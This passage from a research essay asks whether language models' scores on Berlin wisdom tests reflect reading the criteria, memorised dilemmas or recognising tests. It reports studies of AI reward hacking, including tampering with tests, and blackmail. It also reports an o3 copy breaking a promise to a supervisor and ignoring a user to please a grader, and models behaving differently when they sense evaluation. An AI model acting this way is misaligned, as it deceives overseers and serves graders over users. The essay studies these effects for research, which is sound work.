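Sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and German is 1 for an answer in German and 0 otherwise. An English review therefore earned at most 1 point, and a German one at least 10. The prompt did not mention German. A model that had read about Pangolin learned to reply in German 88% of the time and averaged 9.2 points, while one that hadn't read about it never learned to do so and stayed below 1.

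Something similar could happen with wisdom criteria. A model that has read that experts value attention to people's circumstances may try paying such attention early in post-training, and raters who like the result will reinforce it. It would then be hard to tell how much of the habit came from reading and how much from reward.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic subject, reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the person wanted, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. They generated two large collections of documents. One describes Claude as often hacking its rewards and the other says it never does, but neither demonstrates the behaviour. In the largest model, training on the documents about a hacking Claude raised the rate of hacking from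 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the others lowered it to 3.5%.

Both collections also made this model reason about reward more often in its private notes. The rate rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the documents about hacking and to 2.2% with the others. The smaller rise probably occurred because some of the other documents present honest work as the best way to earn reward. Reading about how to score well may therefore make a model think about its score even when the text recommends good behaviour.

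Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to nearly 4,000 journal articles of 15,000 tokens each. Models have probably read much less than that about the Berlin criteria, so they may also have learned less from it.

### Whether the effects last

After realistic post-training, Hu and colleagues' models no longer tampered with tests, and the remaining differences in milder behaviour were small. In a further experiment, some models read documents about a hacking Claude and were then trained on helpful answers, after which they showed very little reward-seeking. But when later training encouraged hacking, they became much more reward-seeking than models that had not read the documents.

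Other documents have contained something closer to sample answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and does the right thing. These models chose the bad option in 9% of similar multiple-choice questions, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. A difference remained after post-training. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the rate was 9% for models trained with the documents and 34% for those trained without them.

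That is an average of more than 2,800 documents of sample answers for each question, compared with three practice answers about Joyce in the Berlin manual.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up that used the same kind of documents and a larger model, similar to o4-mini. After post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but made no consistent difference in conversations or practical tasks. One of the conversational benchmarks, which is fairly close to a wisdom test, presents difficult trade-offs and scores answers on qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes and respect for human agency. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs scored higher on it than the one that had read about good ones, and both scored higher than a model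 that had read neither. The documents may have raised scores simply by making the subject more prominent.

What a model has read can also influence what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by affordability, and the second's by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

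By analogy, post-training that rewards balanced advice might teach a model to apply all five Berlin criteria if it has read them, but only to sound balanced if it hasn't. This is a guess, but if it is right, reading the criteria could raise a model's score without the model trying to please a Berlin rater.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that reading had a more limited effect. The models read a charter with seven rules for assigning trading ships, then practised five of them and learned to follow those five almost perfectly. Reading the charter raised compliance with the two unpractised rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced sample decisions in the documents with plain descriptions.

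A small share of conflicting practice examples was enough to override the charter. One model followed the charter 90% of the time when all its practice examples fitted both the charter and pure profit-seeking. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit instead, this fell to 13%, although the model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. Its model read documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, and defended this view even in debate. The documents were supposed to stop the model from becoming more generally harmful once it learned to hack, but it became more harmful than models that had not read them. Asking a model to list or endorse the five criteria is therefore a poor test of whether it uses them.

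Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a test that gave the model an opportunity for it. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

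Whether later training reinforced what the model had read may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, and the documents' effect lasted. OpenAI's post-training was on mathematics and coding, and the effect mostly faded. In the shipping experiment, a few examples contradicted the charter, and the model largely stopped following it. If developers' post-training rewards balanced, considerate advice, as the Berlin criteria do, then what a model has learned from reading about those criteria has a fairly good chance of lasting.

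### What the grader is believed to reward

A scoring manual, unlike a constitution, describes what someone else will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such information. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. One version of each copy read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another read documents with the two preferences swapped.

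In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot complete its task without that tool.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased this dependence, which is a reason not to rely too much on older experiments that found reading had only weak effects.

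The design needs both of the opposite sets of documents, as the team explains in a summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model reads that wisdom raters reward remarks about culture, and then makes more of them. It could be trying to please the raters, but it could also have concluded that the person asking for advice wants such remarks, or simply reading about culture could have made it more likely to mention culture. Now suppose one copy of the model reads that raters want remarks about culture and users don't, and another reads the reverse. Both have read about culture equally often, so the difference between them shows whose wishes count for more.

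The o3 result doesn't show that models treat Berlin raters the same way. The documents described the grader in the model's own training, while the Berlin manual describes people scoring transcripts at an institute in Germany. To use the manual this way, a model would have to suspect that such raters would read its answer.

### Recognising a test

Models can behave differently when they suspect a test, even if they know nothing about how it is scored. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) reports experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Once the models could infer that they were being evaluated, their answers shifted towards the socially desirable end of the traits, such as calm rather than anxious. *The Personality Trap* (2026)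 cites this as a sign that such questionnaires partly measure a tendency to give socially desirable answers instead of stable traits, but it did not repeat the experiment.

This differs from the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, and their correction would not remove it. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale both to "I worry about things" and to "I keep my cool", but changes these answers to 2 and 4 when the questions look like a test. Their formula would still give a bias of 0, while the trait estimate for anxiety would fall from 3 to 2. The model would appear less anxious, although only its self-presentation had changed.

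More recent work suggests that the problem goes beyond questionnaires. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to be sycophantic (to tell people what they want to hear) also increased their awareness of evaluations. If so, models that are more eager to please may also be better at noticing when they are being scored.

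In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late copy of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

A Berlin dilemma is easy to recognise as a test, because few people who want advice describe a stranger's problem in two sentences and then ask what one should "consider and do". The socially desirable answer is less obvious. On a questionnaire, a model only has to choose the more flattering option, but with a dilemma it has to predict whether the reader would prefer sympathy, caution or a firm recommendation, and only some of these would raise its score on the five criteria.

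### Habits that come from rewards

Kutasov and colleagues trained models to acknowledge uncertainty, which wisdom raters look for, although their research was not about wisdom tests. Training on ordinary examples of a model resisting the temptation to act unethically reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with added instructions, the best of which included "openly acknowledging your uncertainty about the right course of action". They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned to reason in this way without being asked, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

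Another of their datasets looks even more like a wisdom test. Users describe an ethically difficult situation, and the assistant gives thoughtful, nuanced advice, which Claude then revises to fit the constitution more closely. This dataset worked as well as one of the other kind 28 times its size. The revision was crucial, since misconduct rose to 19% without it. The researchers measured how the model behaved when it faced temptation itself, not how good its advice was. But this training also gives a model practice in giving nuanced advice on other people's dilemmas. Anthropic has applied the techniques from this work to its released models since Claude Opus 4.5.

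In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

Rewarding good moral reasoning does not always make answers more balanced. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave a small Google model 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared the quality of their arguments in pairs, and was trained on its own judgments. The researchers hoped that better arguments would lead to better judgment.

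| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent but no better at judging. It wrote "must" and "should" much more often, and "though" and "even if" less often. But it also wrote "may" and "might" more often and recognised ambiguous cases slightly more often, so it didn't become entirely dogmatic.

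It is hard to predict how Berlin raters would score these answers. They might give lower marks on uncertainty because the answers hedge less, but the answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, and longer answers scored higher in the cloud-journey experiment. The study used one small model that acted as its own judge, and ran each version of the training only once. The study is still good evidence that the style a model acquires depends on the reward, so whether post-training favours the Berlin criteria needs to be checked.

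### Four prompts for the same dilemma

An experiment with four prompts could help to separate these explanations. Each prompt contains the same dilemma, together with one of the following:

- nothing else
- a request for a wise response, which did not raise people's average scores
- a statement that raters will score the answer with the Berlin wisdom paradigm
- the same statement with full definitions of the five criteria

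Trained raters would score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. The researchers would have to remove any mention of the criteria by name and keep the answers to a similar length.

Naming the paradigm gives a model two kinds of help. It reveals that the answer is part of a test, and it may also remind the model of criteria it has read. A control prompt with an invented name, such as "the Lübeck wisdom inventory", would reveal only the test. The following scores are invented, but they show the pattern that each explanation predicts on the scale from 1 to 7:

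| Explanation | No cue | "Wise" | Invented name | Berlin paradigm | Full criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has read the criteria and uses them when reminded | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| It gives better answers when it recognises a test | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| It has the habit from post-training | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| It does not know the criteria | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

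The full criteria lead to the same score in every row, so that score alone would not separate the explanations. Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because several explanations can be true of one model. A model that recognises the bare dilemma as a Berlin item might apply the criteria without any cue, and its scores would then look like the result of a habit from post-training. To check this, researchers could give the same prompts to a version of the model from before post-training, with a few examples to show it how to answer.

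The experiment would need about 112 answers to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two prompts. This assumes that the answers are independent and that scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the cloud-journey experiment. With four prompts and ten ratings per answer, researchers would need nearly 4,500 ratings. Detecting a difference of a whole point would take only about ten answers per prompt.

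#### A small gain from the full criteria

A small gain from the last prompt could mean that the model already knew the criteria and was using them. The table shows this pattern for a model that has read the criteria and responds to the name of the paradigm.

But a gain may also be small because the model already scored near the top of the scale. Suppose the criteria would improve an answer by a full point, but average ratings rarely exceed 6.5. A model that scores 6.2 without the criteria can then gain only 0.3 points. Another model might go from 4.2 to 4.5 because it had already learned most of what the criteria contain. Both gain 0.3 points, but only the second model clearly had room to improve.

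Even when a model's score has plenty of room to improve, a small gain would not prove that the model already knew the criteria. It may understand them but fail to apply them, as happened with the shipping charter rules that the model had not practised. It may also distrust the prompt. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach their models about the grader partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model took such a statement for a trap and chose not to follow it.

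A large gain is ambiguous too, because the criteria may only prompt a model to use what it had already learned. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write scoring criteria for 100 moral dilemmas. The models' lists captured 81% to 89% of what philosophers included in theirs, but the models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 54% to 72% on the philosophers' criteria. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, nearly matched GPT-5.4 at writing criteria (86% and 88%) but was clearly worse at meeting them (54% and 68%). Part of the gap comes from the task, since a list can include every consideration and a good answer leaves some out. Still, a model may be able to identify what raters look for but not show it until someone asks, which would be activation in the Berlin group's sense.

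If a model's normal answers already score too close to the top of the scale to improve, researchers could test whether it knows the criteria by asking for a bad answer. They would name the paradigm without giving the criteria, and ask for a fluent, kind response that Berlin raters would score as low as possible. They would then repeat the request with the invented name, which would force the model to guess what to leave out. If scores fall much further with the real name, the model probably knows the criteria.

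## Testing with unpublished and reworded dilemmas

Even without information about the five criteria, a model could do well on Joyce's dilemma by reproducing a memorized high-scoring answer from the Berlin manual. Using unpublished dilemmas can help, but which advantage this removes depends on whether the new dilemma changes the wording, a few facts or the whole problem.

### Looking for traces of memory

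Anyone with access to a model's training text can search it for the test items. Developers usually look for identical strings. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, note that OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. Outsiders seldom have the training text, so they have to question the model instead.

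Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' knowledge of four common questionnaires on personality, values and morality. In one task, the model got only a questionnaire's name and an item's number and had to write the item. In another, the researchers hid the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and the model had to supply it.

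The average model did poorly on the first task. Its reconstructions were about as similar in meaning to the real items (0.31) as a short definition of the trait was (0.32). GPT-5 scored 0.56, and it supplied the hidden word in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%.

Some hidden words are easy to guess, and Han and colleagues had no model they could be sure was not trained on the questionnaires, so they used the weakest models as a rough baseline. This baseline ranged from 16% to 41% depending on the questionnaire. Wisdom researchers could get a better baseline by also hiding words in newly written dilemmas. If a model correctly fills in that Joyce's degree is in business and that her son has two children, but cannot fill similar gaps in a new dilemma, the Joyce dilemma was probably in its training data.

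A model that fails such a memory test may still have trained on the test items. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that has trained on a reworded item will not necessarily complete the original text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most detectors based on memory did little better than chance on reasoning models that had trained on test items with worked solutions. Comparing scores on old items with scores on changed or new ones is therefore a safer way to look for the effect of exposure.

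### Reworded and parallel items

Rewording is the easiest change to make, but it removes little of the advantage a model gains from having trained on a test. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, on paraphrases of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. In one paraphrase, Janet's ducks "produce" 16 eggs each day instead of laying them. The model's score on the original problems rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. A search for matching strings would have missed the paraphrases. This was an extreme case, since the model trained on a reworded copy of the same test used to score it, but it shows that the advantage can persist through a change of wording in either direction. Published variants of the Berlin dilemmas could therefore help a model with the originals.

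The next step is to write new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The researchers kept 1,205 of 2,108 drafts, after discarding those with disputed answers and matching the rest to GSM8K by the size of their answers.

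They also checked whether the two sets were alike. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops (a rank correlation of about .6), which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The leading models of 2024 showed hardly any drop. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do arithmetic even though exposure to the old problems had inflated its score.

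A small drop in score may be less reassuring than it looks, because the model may have trained on the same problems in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such training examples *semantic duplicates*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, and found duplicates for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of those in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

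They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and tested it on both halves.

| Training | Items with duplicates in training | Other items of the same test | A different test with detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 28% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| Reworded versions | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |

The model improved as much on items it had not seen as on those it had trained on. It did not improve on the other test, but it scored so close to chance there (about 24%) that a real gain might not have shown. In a more realistic experiment, each duplicated item had four reworded versions among 10,000 training examples. Three different models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen items than after clean training.

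Training on reworded logic puzzles did not help with other logic puzzles, but training on reworded programming problems also raised scores on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning. Still, a model that has trained on many Berlin-style dilemmas with good answers may do better on all such dilemmas, including unpublished ones. New items would remove the benefit of remembering a particular case, but not of practicing the format. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. For wisdom, this could be a long exchange with someone who needs advice, instead of a short dilemma about a stranger.

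### Changing the facts

Paraphrases and parallel items change a problem's familiar wording, but the old method still solves it. In mathematics, *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes these simple changes from hard ones, where a small edit makes the old method fail. Hard changes are more revealing because a model that follows a remembered method will get the answer wrong.

The best-known example comes from tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could match nine-year-olds on such tests. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed details that should reverse the answer. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the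 bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should look in the basket. If the cat is instead *on* the box in plain view and John looks around the room, he should know where it is, but GPT-3.5 still chose the basket.

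By 2026 the two stories and Ullman's changes to them were public. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new tasks on the same principles and gave them to four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini. The last column below shows the four models' average published score, which includes half marks for nearly correct reasoning or a corrected mistake.

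| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 on Ullman's version: probability of the wrong answer | Four reasoning models on new versions: share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| The person cannot read the label | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 97% | 94% |
| The person filled and labelled the container | 87% | 88% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
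| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| The person has heard about the move | 97% | 100% |

The newer models handled most of the changes well, and reasoning before answering helped. Claude earned 71% of the points when it reasoned first and 50% when it didn't. But all four models failed when an object had moved in plain view. In one of these tasks, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

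That remark sounds like a model matching a new story to a remembered one, but de Haan and colleagues doubt this because they think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) similarly concluded that models often failed the transparent bag task because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. Memory and a missing inference can also combine, since a model that misses the change will fall back on the familiar answer. The scoring is questionable too, because a person who has just walked in might well glance at the chest first. People's answers to the same tasks would help settle this.

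These four models are more than a year old, but the problem persists. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but remaining brittle when the tasks change slightly.

Medical ethics dilemmas are closer to a wisdom test. Mind Matters (2025) quotes *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, in which Soffer, Sorin and colleagues gave seven models altered puzzles and ethical dilemmas, ten times each. The models often gave the "expected" answer and ignored the specifics of the case. In a summary from Mount Sinai, the New York health system behind the study, Soffer describes the changes as simple tweaks to familiar cases. The published examples are ones where models struggled, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is.

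Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table and not learned to multiply. The argument is persuasive when a model fails in the same way across many changed cases, but a single failure is weaker evidence, since wise people sometimes misread a card too. Models can also react to changes that don't affect the meaning. An earlier version of Ullman's paper wrongly reported one failure, apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space. Researchers who reword a dilemma should therefore use several versions, or they may mistake such instability for memorisation.

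### Four ways to change Joyce's dilemma

The following changes to the dilemma about Joyce, her new firm and her two small grandchildren are examples written for this comparison.

| Change | Example | Advantage it removes | Advantage that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Joyce becomes Marianne, a widow of 61 with a new company and a son who is raising two toddlers alone | Memory of the exact words | Memory of the published answers, which still fit |
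| Parallel dilemma | A retired bus driver finally gets a place on a sailing crew when his sister breaks her hip | Memory of details such as Joyce's employees | Practice with conflicts between one's own plans and family duty |
| Changed facts | The son's two children are 19 and 21 | The benefit of repeating the usual answer, which is now wrong | Little, if the model overlooks the ages |
| Wholly new dilemma | A man learns that his late father had a second family, and his half-sister wants to meet his mother | Memory of the case and of its structure | Practice with the format, and knowledge of the criteria |

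For the third version, someone would have to record separately whether the answer takes account of the children's ages. Berlin raters ignore which decision an answer recommends, so an answer about nurseries and bedtime stories might still get a decent score.

The 2026 journal version of *Imagining and building wise machines* discusses both parallel and new dilemmas. Johnson and colleagues note that psychologists' tasks appear in training data, so anyone testing a model with them must substitute problems that have a similar structure but different surface details. They were referring to tests of theory of mind and analogical reasoning, which usually score only the final answer and provide little context. They warn against simply transferring this approach to wisdom.

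The proposed wisdom tests would start from tasks that measure wise reasoning in people and use new, detailed variants of them. Human raters would score the answers, or other models would if their scores agreed. Some problems should be ones an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out a morally doubtful request.

They ask for detail because they think wisdom depends on context, so a test case must contain enough context to resemble a real situation. Joyce's card has only a few sentences, and each one matters. A richer version might be twenty messages between Joyce and her son, including one where he mentions in passing that he has started drinking again. A model could not answer this well by recalling the published discussion of Joyce, and it would have to find the important line itself. But the longer version is a different test, so existing human scores would no longer apply.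 If a model did worse on it, the cause could be the length of the text and not the loss of a remembered answer.

### Estimating the effect of exposure

In an invented example, a model scores 6.1 on published Berlin dilemmas and 5.2 on new ones. The drop could occur because the model had already seen the published dilemmas or because the new ones are harder. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

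| | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| People | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Model's lead | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

People also score 0.3 points lower on the new dilemmas, which suggests that these are harder by that amount. The rest of the model's drop is the estimated effect of exposure:

(6.1 − 5.2) − (3.6 − 3.3) = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

Without exposure to the published dilemmas, the model would have scored about 5.5 on them. It would still lead people by 1.9 points, but some of that lead may come from knowing the criteria. The calculation doesn't correct for this, because knowing the criteria should help about equally with old and new dilemmas.

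The estimate is reliable only if the model has not seen the new dilemmas and the people have not met the old ones in a psychology course. Raters must not know which set an answer belongs to, or whether a person or a model gave it. Exposure to the old dilemmas must also not improve answers to the new ones. If it adds 0.9 points to scores on the old dilemmas and 0.3 to scores on the new, which the results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest is possible, the calculation will give 0.6, a third less than the true effect on the old ones.

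It also assumes that extra difficulty lowers the model's score as much as it lowers people's scores. This is doubtful near the top of a scale that ends at 7. Dilemmas that lower people's scores by 0.3 points might lower a very good model's score by only 0.1, and the exposure effect would then be 0.8. The scale's upper limit can also hide part of the exposure effect, just as it can hide a gain from reading the criteria.

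Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use a more flexible correction for difficulty. They give the original test and a new version to a range of reference models, then fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its new one. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new version and 72% on the original. The curve predicts 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The kind of inflation they measure depends on the new version. Paraphrases reveal memory of the wording, new items reveal memory of the particular problems, and a different test of the same ability reveals skills that don't extend beyond the original test.

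This method is harder to apply to wisdom. Zhang and colleagues could check their arithmetic problems on two models older than the public test, but the Berlin dilemmas were published before any large language model existed. People are therefore the natural reference group. Hardly any people score between 5 and 6, where this model's scores lie, so researchers would have to extend the curve into a range where they have almost no data.

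#### Why the number of dilemmas matters

Some dilemmas happen to suit a model better than others. If its lead over people varies from dilemma to dilemma with a standard deviation of s, and each set contains n dilemmas, the standard error of the estimate is:

SE = s√(2/n)

With s = 0.5, which is only an assumption, an estimate of 0.6 would have these margins:

| Dilemmas in each set | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
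|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.3 to 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.19 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

With four dilemmas in each set, the data would be compatible with no exposure effect. Asking the model for a hundred answers to each dilemma would not help much, because it would measure performance on those four precisely without showing whether they happen to suit the model. The Berlin manual contains only fourteen old dilemmas, which would leave a standard error of 0.13 even with an unlimited supply of new ones. Researchers could get a more precise estimate from those fourteen by writing a parallel for each and comparing the scores pair by pair, because the two dilemmas in a pair would share some of what makes them easy for a model.

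### The cost of new dilemmas

Even careful writers cannot be sure that a new dilemma is as hard as an old one, and some of the emotional-intelligence tests that ChatGPT rewrote were much easier or harder than the originals. The checks used on GSM1k would also work for dilemmas. Some people could try to spot the new dilemma among old ones, and others could answer both kinds. Dilemmas would take more work to score than arithmetic problems, whose answers are either right or wrong, because each Berlin answer needs ten ratings. Thirty human answers to each of 28 dilemmas would make 840 transcripts and 8,400 ratings, and would require 420 participants if each person answered two dilemmas.

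Collecting the human answers online would be cheaper, but participants might paste the dilemma into a chatbot. The "human" score would then partly be a model's, which would spoil the comparison, and the dilemma would reach a company that may train on it. The Berlin method of recording people while they think aloud in a laboratory reduces this risk.

Researchers usually test a model by sending it the dilemmas through the developer's service. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers typically don't train on such data, but they held back a small number of finished problems as a precaution. If a later model does better on the problems already sent than on those held back, the sent problems have probably leaked. Researchers can avoid this risk by running open-weight models on their own computers, but many of the strongest models are not open-weight.

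Outsiders cannot judge whether unpublished dilemmas are fair or well written. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origin reached 95%. Release lets others check the work, but the test is then no longer secret. Yang and colleagues call for single-use exams, and Spiesberger and colleagues call for a growing pool of test items, sampled at random for each test. For wisdom tests, either plan would require new human answers for every batch of dilemmas, since the correction of 0.3 in the example holds only for the dilemmas used to calculate it.

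A dilemma can also leak without anyone publishing its text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that filters that remove exact questions from training data can leave behind paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions. A research article that summarises a secret dilemma and quotes one good answer may give the next model most of what it needs to score well on it.

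## Testing with undisclosed criteria and raters who use none

New dilemmas do little to stop a model from targeting the scoring criteria, so researchers who want to know how much this targeting adds to a score have to change what earns credit. They can score answers by rules the model hasn't seen, choose dilemmas where the familiar rules lead to bad advice, or ask people which answers are wise without giving them any rules.

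### Rules that only the raters know

Researchers should fix undisclosed criteria before anyone reads the model's answers. Otherwise they might, without meaning to, choose whatever rules make the model look wise or foolish. *Imagining and building wise machines* also recommends criteria specified in advance, but does not discuss keeping them secret. One criterion might be whether an answer names the fact that would change the advice, and another whether it leaves out considerations that make no difference. (These are only illustrations, since a printed criterion is no longer undisclosed.)

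Researchers would first have to try a secret criterion on people, because secrecy doesn't make it a good measure of wisdom. Trained raters should agree on the scores, and people whom others have nominated as wise should score above average. Ideally, the scores should also predict something outside the test. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, a study of brain activity and advice-giving, cites a finding that scores for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking in people's advice predicted clinical psychologists' assessments of the potential for suicide prevention. Those three criteria are public and resemble the Berlin ones, but the same check would work for secret criteria.

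Deciding how closely the secret criteria should resemble the published ones is harder. Suppose that people average 3 on both sets, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model scores 6 on the published set. If people's scores on the two sets correlate at .6, those who are three standard deviations above average on one set are, on average, 1.8 above on the other. The expected score on the secret set is therefore 4.8 rather than another 6, and individuals vary around that expectation.

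| Correlation between the two sets among people | Expected score on the secret set | Range for 95% of people with a 6 on the published set |
|---|---|---|
| .3 | 3.9 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| .6 | 4.8 | 3.2 to 6.4 |
| .9 | 5.7 | 4.8 to 6.6 |

With a correlation of .9, a score of 4 would be very suspicious. But criteria that similar would probably reward the same features, so a model that targets the published set would do well on both. With a correlation of .3, targeting the published set would help much less, but a 4 would be exactly what one expects from an honest test-taker. A moderate correlation is probably the best compromise, and even then only a large shortfall would mean much. (The calculation also assumes that the relation between the scores holds at levels that very few people reach.)

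A model may also infer the secret criteria. Job candidates can often guess what assessors are rating, and the teamwork test with the withheld key showed how much a model can achieve with general knowledge of a field's norms. Researchers could ask the model afterwards what it thinks the raters were looking for, then compare its scores on the criteria it guessed and those it missed. Much higher scores on the criteria it guessed would suggest criterion-targeting but wouldn't prove it, because a good adviser might also find some criteria easy to guess when they obviously matter in the case.

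### Dilemmas that call for a firm answer

A test can also use cases where the usual tentative, tolerant answer is wrong. This is compatible with the Berlin theory, since Baltes and Staudinger exempt certain universal values from value relativism. Here is an invented example:

> At half past seven in the morning, Martin notices that a colleague at the bus depot smells of alcohol and is slurring his words. The colleague is about to drive 30 children to school. He says that he is going through a divorce, has driven this route for twenty years and knows his own limits. What should Martin consider and do?

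A direct answer might be:

> He can't drive this morning. I would take the keys, call the manager and get another driver. The children can be late. I would make sure he doesn't drive himself home either, and talk to him about the divorce another day.

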